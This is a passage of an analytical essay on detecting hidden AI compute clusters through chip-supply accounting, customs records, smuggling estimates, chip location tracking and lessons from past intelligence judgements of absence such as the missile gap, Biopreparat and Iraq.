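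To distinguish a stock of 100,000 chips from none, the analyst would need a combined error of about 50,000 chips. This requires knowing both supply and located chips to within about 2%, instead of the 10% and 15% in the example. Nobody has published figures for China that are nearly this precise.

Errors in the estimates of supply and of chips in known data centres sometimes cancel. If an analyst overestimates the 910C's performance by 10% in both, the remainder is only 10% too high. But shared assumptions can also hide chips. If the analyst took the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger campus from sales records, they would still count any chips that Huawei had moved elsewhere as located.

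Errors in an assumption applied to many sites don't average out. If an analyst had applied Epoch's 76% rack-use figure for Horinger to every site in the example, but the racks were actually full, the located chips would come to 2.2 million, more than the estimated supply.

Burnt-out chips add to the uncertainty because ChinaTalk doesn't deduct them. If 5% of the 1.8 million H100e in China had burnt out, 90,000 H100e would seem to be missing. A government could also write off working chips as broken and move them to a secret site.

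China would face the same problem on a larger scale if it drew up a ledger for the United States. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. A 1% error in that figure is 230,000 H100e, more than twice the size of a hidden cluster of 100,000. Nvidia's published accounts would help China estimate total sales, but it would still have to work out where the chips went.

Sales records for individual buyers would reduce these errors much more than better national estimates would. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, each country's authorities would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then compare them with the clusters that owners declare. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium. With a serial number for every chip, an analyst could look for particular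 missing chips instead of subtracting one large estimate from another. A foreign government would still have to trust that the records were complete, and the records would not help trace chips that a buyer had secretly resold.

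## Customs records and estimates of chip smuggling

Smuggled chips are the hardest entry in the chip ledger to estimate because smugglers have reason to hide how many they move. But the chips still have to cross borders, and customs offices record what crosses, so an analyst can search those records for diverted chips. Finding no sign of diversion in the records does not establish that few chips were diverted.

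### What customs records contain

When goods cross a border, the importer or exporter declares their tariff code, value, weight, country of origin and destination, and governments publish totals from these declarations. The carrier also issues a bill of lading (an air waybill if the goods fly), which names the sender and recipient and briefly describes the cargo. Some countries release such records, and data companies sell them.

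Tariff codes don't identify a chip's model, and World Trade Atlas warns that codes of this sort cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses one code for processors and another for servers and similar machines as stand-ins for AI hardware. In 2023 the world imported $304 billion of goods under the processor code and $35 billion under the server code. In the largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), 141,000 H100 equivalents cost $2.5 billion. At that price, 100,000 H100 equivalents would cost about $1.8 billion, or 0.6% of 2023 imports under the processor code.

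Weight and value together are more informative. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg and costs roughly $250,000, or nearly $2,000 per kilogram, several times as much as a typical laptop. However, the shipper fills in the customs form and can lie. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected 72 servers that were about to be re-exported from the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipping papers listed them as computer parts, and the officers had to look inside the machines to find that they held AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

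Some shippers do name the chip in their records. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of Nvidia A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that studies illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy some 540 chips at $25,000 each. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 smuggled chips, so C4ADS found roughly one in a thousand this way. Searching shipping records for the names of restricted chips will mostly catch smugglers who didn't try to hide them, and C4ADS itself says that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

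Customs records also contain little information about where goods go next. In March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Taiwan's figures don't show whether the AI servers among these computers were installed in Malaysian data centres or sent on to China.

### When two countries' records disagree

Analysts can learn more by comparing the exporting country's records with the importing country's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises such a comparison from September 2026. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in its largest case, $3.2 billion, the size of the gap, would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000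 H100e.

Such a gap can arise without smuggling, because customs offices often record imports by country of origin. China may count a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as Malaysian, while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia assembles many servers, and TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relays a report that one company's new plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. Still, smuggling would explain why so much is missing from Malaysia's records, since exporters there have more reason to lie than importers in China, where the law does not forbid the sale of these chips.

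As with electricity statistics, a government could leave a secret project out of its import figures, and the two countries' records might then agree. Matching records are therefore weaker evidence against a secret project than against private smuggling.

### From Supermicro to China

The largest case concerns servers from a company that American prosecutors call only "the U.S. Manufacturer", widely believed to be the Californian firm Supermicro. Prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun, but not the company itself. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Much of the case is still only alleged, because Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive.

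A scheme to divert AI servers to China began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A company in Southeast Asia, the customer on paper, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports. Others then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

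In December 2025 a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that the buyer supposedly had in storage. The servers were already in China, and the conspirators had filled a warehouse with thousands of dummies. They used hair dryers to peel labels off packages and stuck the labels on the dummies (Fortune, 2026). The number of machines and their serial numbers would have matched the paperwork, but switching on a random sample would have exposed the fraud.

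Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* lists the dummy servers and false documents among the alleged deceptions. This evidence comes from inside the scheme, as do the encrypted messages in Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. The export papers showed a buyer in a permitted country, but according to the indictment, that buyer had no room to store or use so many servers. Comparing its orders with its data centres could have raised suspicion much earlier.

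Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and a court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The public therefore learned of the spring 2025 shipments about ten months afterwards, which is probably too late to stop a training run, and learned of the whole scheme nearly two and a half years after it began. There had been some warning, however. In 2024 the short-seller Hindenburg Research accused Supermicro of extensive sanctions evasion, which the company denied, according to The Stack. The Commerce Department had also put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the indictment.

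### Chips that inspectors could not find

Another way to find diverted chips is to compare what a company bought with what it has installed. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so, which Epoch AI counts as 111,000 H100 equivalents, are unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit or storage.

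Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. But its general counsel had put Megaspeed on a list of banned customers that June, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was banned because Nvidia had been unable to carry out some inspections of its shipments.

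At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating. He may be right about Megaspeed, but finding no proof means little if the inspectors could not see all the shipments.

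### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Known cases are not enough to determine how many chips were smuggled, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One estimate is based on chips that disappeared from legal supply chains (diversion), and the other on sellers inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate is based on twelve cases from indictments and press investigations. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s (H100e), which Epoch rounds to nearly 300,000. That is about a quarter of the compute that China imported lawfully or made itself. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nine tenths of the documented total. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in Malaysia, that total would fall to about 171,000 H100e.

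Epoch treats this total as possibly too high or too low. Some allegations may be wrong, and some chips may never have reached China, but other schemes have surely gone unnoticed. It therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China, along with between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It reduces all the figures by about another 20% to account for inaccurate reports, then divides by the share of all smuggling that it thinks has come to light, with a central estimate of 25%.

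A simplified version of this calculation is

$$T = \frac{E \times a}{q}$$

where $T$ is the total, $E$ the H100e that reached China according to the known cases, $a$ the accuracy of the reports and $q$ the share of smuggling that has come to light. Taking the middle of each range for Supermicro and Megaspeed gives an $E$ of about 190,000. With $a$ at 0.8 and $q$ at 0.25, $T$ is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

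The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by how much each one sells. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described one of 2,000. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, when the US was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20. One seller reportedly handled almost $400 million of this.

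Based on such reports, Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It usually assumes that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit during the H20 ban. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a reporter could find, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

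Combining the two gives Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch's count and comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

### Why the range is so wide

Most of the width comes from $q$, the share of smuggling that has come to light. In the simplified calculation, raising $q$ to 80% lowers the total to 190,000 H100e and reducing it to 10% raises the total to 1.5 million. This alone reproduces nearly the whole range of the diversion estimate. (Epoch's main text gives 10–80% as the 90% range for $q$, though a footnote gives 10–60%.)

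Nobody has measured $q$ for chips. Epoch's estimate draws partly on the detection rates it uses for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch argues that investigators find a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because once they catch a repeat offender they can trace earlier shipments too. That seems reasonable, but it is an analogy. A $q$ of 25% means that about 455,000 H100e went unnoticed, which would take seven more schemes like the two big ones, or about 200 like the average of the other ten. Seven more schemes that large seems like a lot to me if each needs thousands of servers from the same few manufacturers. Hundreds of small schemes are easier to believe, given how many sellers reporters found.

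The combined range is also narrower than the evidence justifies. Epoch averages random draws from the two estimates, so a high draw from one is often offset by a low draw from the other. This is fair if the estimates' errors are independent. If both estimates are wrong in the same direction, for instance because reporters exaggerate, the range would be closer to 200,000 to 1.9 million.

### Earlier estimates

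In 2023, researchers expected smuggling to grow from a small base. *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, describes a scenario in which a few cloud companies act as fronts and buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server makers. The allegations in the Supermicro case fit this scenario well. The report took 25,000 advanced chips a year as the scale at which smuggling would partly defeat the export controls, and Epoch's median estimate for 2024 is nearly seven times that.

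*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Part of the evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

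The 140,000 figure and Epoch's 660,000 are not directly comparable, because the first is a number of chips in a single year and the second is H100e over the whole period. The table compares estimates of the same quantities, with 90% ranges in brackets. The earlier estimate is from CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
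| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch estimates about 25–30% more chips in each year but over 50% more H100-equivalents, because it thinks smugglers moved newer and faster chips. The agreement on chip numbers provides less support than it appears to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

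Using Epoch's median instead of ChinaTalk's smuggling figure would add about 200,000 H100e to the supply side of China's chip ledger.

### How much clean trade records can rule out

If Epoch is roughly right, smugglers built up a stock of chips comparable to a leading American AI lab's, while most of their shipments went unnoticed by the public. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that a rival is secretly importing chips for a large cluster, and the analyst's search has a 25% chance of exposing such an operation. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to 7.7%.

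Even 25% is too high for a judgement about the present, because it includes cases discovered long after the chips had moved. If only 5% of such operations are discovered while still under way, the probability falls to 9.5%.

If a state used several smuggling networks, investigators would be more likely to find at least one. But each discovery would reveal only part of the total, as with scattered data centres, and would probably look like ordinary commercial smuggling.

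A good reply to this pessimism is that smuggling chips to many private buyers is different from one state assembling a hidden cluster. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the western deserts. That is about 3,200 per site, and the plans were public enough for journalists to find. By Epoch's median estimate, a state that wanted 100,000 H100e at one secret site would have needed about 15% of all the compute smuggled through 2025. It would also have had to install and power the chips without anyone noticing, which dispersed private buyers never had to do.

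This is a good reason not to treat 660,000 smuggled H100e as evidence of a hidden state cluster, but it doesn't make clean trade records stronger evidence against one. The Supermicro scheme allegedly moved between about 70,000 and 141,000 H100e through a single front company, so one channel could supply a large cluster. Reporters found much of the resale market through advertisements, which a state buyer would have no need to place. A state could also buy chips that private owners had already smuggled in, which would require no further border crossing. The case against a hidden state cluster therefore has to rest mainly on searches for buildings, power and people.

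### Checking where chips are

Inspectors could do better if chips reported their own location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software sends data from the servers to Nvidia, which uses these data and communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

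The delay before a chip replies limits how far away it can be, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within $t$ milliseconds is at most $100t$ km away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km and cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since network congestion also causes delays.

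The check must also identify which chip replied, because a smuggler could otherwise leave one chip in Malaysia to reply to checks meant for many others. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove their identity cryptographically, but that this feature does not cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

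The main benefit of tracking for a negative judgement is that a missing report is itself evidence. If a smuggler disconnects a chip, it stops reporting, and an inspector knows which chip to ask about. Some chips will stop reporting because they are broken or under repair. If 2% of a million tracked chips were silent for such reasons, a smuggler might hide 5,000 among those 20,000, but could hardly hide 100,000.

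Fleet Intelligence's coverage is still small, at just over 100,000 GPUs. If the number it monitors is still near that figure, it is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia has given no timetable for the requirement, and that the number of chips covered does not show how well the system prevents diversion. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

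### The Chip Security Act and the hearings

The Chip Security Act would put such checks into law by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved the act's inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Congress had not yet passed that bill at the time.

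How much this adds to detection depends on which mechanism the department chooses. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Location signals would add the most, and company statements the least, because people who stage dummy servers will also sign false forms. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia never put this in writing, but its new requirement for neoclouds suggests that Foster is right about at least part of the technology.

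Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The dummy servers support this objection, because staging thousands of them takes time. Rehman also criticises giving the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

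The hearings add less to detection than the act would, but they may help investigators reconstruct past shipments. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. Records that link serial numbers to buyers would help most. Nvidia's own knowledge seems limited, since Huang said smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that after closed sessions with Huang and the general counsel, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip maker.

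Better tracking would mostly reduce uncertainty about future diversion of American chips. It would not locate the hundreds of thousands of H100e that smugglers had probably moved to China by the end of 2025, or cover Huawei-made chips. A chip's location also would not reveal who is using it, so a Chinese developer could rent a properly registered cluster in Malaysia without being flagged.

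## How past intelligence judgements of absence turned out

Nobody outside government knows of a hidden AI cluster that analysts searched for and later confirmed, so the methods described so far have no track record of their own. But analysts have made similar judgements about missiles, biological weapons and nuclear plants. In several cases, defectors, inspectors or archives later showed whether those judgements were right.

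### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). American politicians soon feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead big enough for a successful surprise attack. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the official estimates with the number of launchers that analysts later established. The table shows how many ICBM launchers American agencies thought the Soviet Union had, or would have, in mid-1961. The row for August 1960 comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 estimates are for that month instead of mid-1961.

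| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | low end of the range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Actual number, mid-1961 | 4 | | |

The early estimates were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing, the SS-6, in large numbers. Khrushchev claimed that mass production had already begun, and CIA analysts accepted this in 1959. Their best evidence against a crash programme was that the Soviets had flown few tests. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but the Soviets had made only 15 by August. The United States could detect these flights fairly reliably, so the panel was right to conclude that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace.

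Launch sites were much harder to find. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and called four others possible. The Air Force argued that the search was missing the sites. CIA analysts agreed that American U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But they had also calculated from the American missile programme that a force of 500 missiles could take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They found no sign of an effort that large, and Parkinson and Potter say this absence "could not be explained away". Yet the CIA's estimate for mid-1961 hardly changed that year, because nobody could say how much of such an effort the available sources would have revealed.

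Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite, returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down a U-2 and ended those flights. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. Analysts also knew roughly where to look. The SS-6 missile weighed about 230 tonnes and used fuel that could not stay in it for long, so it needed massive launchers with their own rail tracks. The newer launch complexes also depended on rail spurs. Images of the test range showed what both kinds of launcher looked like.

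The agencies explained their new figure in the estimate of 21 September 1961, now public in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found three complexes under construction and possibly a fourth, but the pads seemed to suit a smaller missile that was still failing many of its tests. They therefore judged that only a few complexes existed, and set the upper limit at 25 launchers to allow for some they had missed.

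Images of half the likely area were enough to answer the most important question, which was whether the Soviet Union had the large missile force that Washington feared. According to the 1960 estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the Air Force's projected force of 200 Soviet launchers would be able to severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo by about mid-1961. A typical new complex had eight launchers, so 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. Suppose analysts recognised only half of the complexes in their images, so that each complex had a 25% chance of being found, and suppose the complexes did not share a disguise. The chance of missing all 25 would be $0.75^{25}$, or about 1 in 1,300. A force of 24 launchers would need only three complexes, and the chance of missing all three would be 42%, so the search could hardly distinguish 10 launchers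 from 25.

Analysts also had some evidence of how well the search worked. The State Department version that includes the estimate's later paragraphs reports that analysts had firmly identified about 50 sites for medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union, with some 200 launch pads. These sites stood in woods that hid them from the ground. Images that revealed so many of them would probably also have revealed a large number of the bigger ICBM complexes, had they existed.

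Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, also reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to appear stronger than he was. Analysts worked out that an ICBM other than the SS-6 had exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, which suggested that Moscow was waiting for a better missile.

The search still had weaknesses. Analysts had suspected only three of the five confirmed or possible complexes before they saw the images. They could neither confirm nor rule out launchers at Plesetsk, the site in northern Russia where the Soviet Union based its SS-6s, and did not firmly identify the site until 1962. The Air Force dissented with an estimate of about 50 launchers, partly because it thought Soviet foreign policy too aggressive for a country with few ICBMs. This argument supports a higher prior but doesn't change what the images showed.

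The forecast of 75–125 launchers for mid-1963 was also accurate, since the actual number was 91. But the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that later in the 1960s analysts tended to underestimate Soviet forces, especially when forecasting several years ahead. The 1961 judgement was sound when it was made, but it didn't show how much the Soviet Union could build afterwards.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

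In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

American officials never concluded that there was no Soviet programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and the following year the United States publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, an explanation some respected Western scientists found plausible. Western agencies largely missed the scale of the effort and how much of it took place in civilian institutes.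 They learned this from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989, and then from Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that year that the programme had existed.

Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the equipment inside also has peaceful uses. A tank that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine, and a legitimate factory may need high fences and air filters too. British and American experts toured four of the institutes in January 1991, saw chambers for testing germ aerosols, and left convinced that the work was military, but their hosts denied everything and the inspection did not immediately settle the matter.

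The closest AI parallel to Biopreparat is retasking an existing data centre, which satellite images can't reveal either. A newly built hidden cluster is a weaker parallel, because analysts can at least count known data centres and look for an extra one.

Biopreparat also provides some evidence about how fast large secrets leak, a question that Grimes's estimates from three American scandals left open. If only 3,000 of its employees understood its purpose, his highest leak rate implies a 0.04% chance that the secret would last the roughly fifteen years until Pasechnik defected, and his lowest implies an 83% chance. One case can't establish a rate, especially one that is famous because the secret lasted so long, but it is a good reason to prefer the lower rates for a one-party state. At those rates, the absence of leaks from insiders is only weak evidence that a rival has no hidden cluster.

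### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Their conclusion was correct, but it covered only what Iraq had declared. Iraq was running a large secret nuclear weapons programme at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

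American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was trying to get a nuclear bomb and were free to search for its programme, but they found little of it. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the 1991 Gulf War, the target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began. United Nations inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. If we treat the target list as everything the search had found, the detection rate was at most 10%.

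Analysts missed Iraq's main uranium enrichment programme partly because they were looking for the wrong technology. They expected Iraq to use centrifuges, and it did have a centrifuge project, but the main programme used large electromagnets, which bend a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as inefficient. Western agencies learned the details of Iraq's programme from an engineer who defected after the Gulf War, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed the magnets on trucks as Iraqi soldiers tried to move them away.

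Iraq also disguised the sites. David Kay, who led some of the inspections, later said that the enrichment plant at Tarmiya had no security fence of its own, because it stood inside a large military zone, and seemed to have too little electricity for enrichment. An underground cable supplied it from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away, which is about as much power as a cluster of 100,000 H100e needs. Today's satellites would be far more likely than those of the 1980s to catch the digging for such a cable. But Tarmiya shows that a state can hide a power connection of this size from analysts who are looking at the building, so an apparent lack of power is not conclusive.

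A state that wants a secret cluster badly enough may also accept inefficient technology, such as older chips or ones made for video games. An analyst who tracks only the newest Nvidia and Huawei chips would not count these.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Twelve years later the same agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 they judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people that the United States led, searched the country with full access. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. (Soldiers did find several thousand old chemical shells, most of them corroded. "Iraq has no chemical weapons" was therefore false, while "Iraq has no usable stockpile" was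 true, which is why a negative judgement needs a stated size.)

Before the 2003 Iraq war, US intelligence agencies had found little direct evidence of weapons of mass destruction and attributed this to Iraqi concealment. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised that reasoning in 2004. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong". It found that analysts had accepted reports that fitted their theory and discounted those that did not.

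The analysts had some excuse. Iraq had hidden a great deal before 1991, and in 1995 the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel led it to admit more about its past biological weapons work. No inspectors were in the country between December 1998 and November 2002, so finding nothing in those years was only weak evidence of absence. Inspectors then returned and carried out about 700 inspections at some 400 sites, including ones that Western agencies had recommended, and found no active programme. An analyst who was 90% sure of hidden weapons, and who gave these inspections an 80% chance of finding them if they existed, should have become only about 64% sure. The agencies did not lower their confidence comparably before the invasion in March 2003.

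Much of the suspicion that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons came from an Iraqi air force document, which suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Iraq could not show what had happened to them. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that he had to assume they were unaccounted for unless Iraq produced evidence to the contrary. Many listeners took "unaccounted for" to mean "hidden", but the discrepancy more likely came from wartime confusion, bad records and bombs that Iraq had destroyed without keeping proof. Analysts could make the same mistake by assuming that any chips missing from an accounting of China's supply are hidden.

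One correct judgement of absence concerned Iraq's nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived it. His inspectors had good reason to expect signs if it had. They knew the old programme's sites and staff, could enter buildings without warning, took samples, and saw that much of the industrial equipment had decayed.

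### How the IAEA judges that a state has no undeclared material

The IAEA changed its inspections after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The newer system tries to check both. It can lead the IAEA to a systematic negative judgement, called the "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

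The first part is accounting for declared material. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This plays the same role as the size S in a claim about AI clusters. At each plant, inspectors compare the operator's books with what they measure themselves:

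$$\text{MUF} = B + R - W - E$$

where $B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $R$ the material received, $W$ the material that left, $E$ the stock measured at the end, and MUF the "material unaccounted for". It is the nuclear version of the unexplained remainder, and inspectors have to decide whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't rule out the theft of one bomb's worth at such a plant, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks. The chip ledger can be far less precise, because 100,000 H100e is about 6% of the compute inside China by ChinaTalk's figures. An inspector could also count chips individually, whereas some of the plutonium in a processing plant is dissolved in pipes and tanks. But the IAEA starts from the state's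 own records and measures the material on site, while a foreign analyst has to estimate every term in the chip ledger from outside China.

The second part is the search for undeclared material, which requires most states to agree to an additional protocol. Under the protocol, a state also reports on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA then compares the declarations with its samples, trade data, scientific publications, satellite images and information from other governments. It draws the broader conclusion if it finds no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

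The IAEA's Additional Protocol can lead a country to disclose secret nuclear work before inspectors find it. South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004, and that August the country disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

Nuclear inspectors can find particles from enrichment or uranium processing many years after the work ends. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concerns undeclared material and activities at three Iranian locations, which the agency judged to have been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. A room that once held 10,000 AI chips keeps no such trace, so inspectors who arrive after the chips are removed would need records, witnesses or old images.

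### How many states the broader conclusion covers

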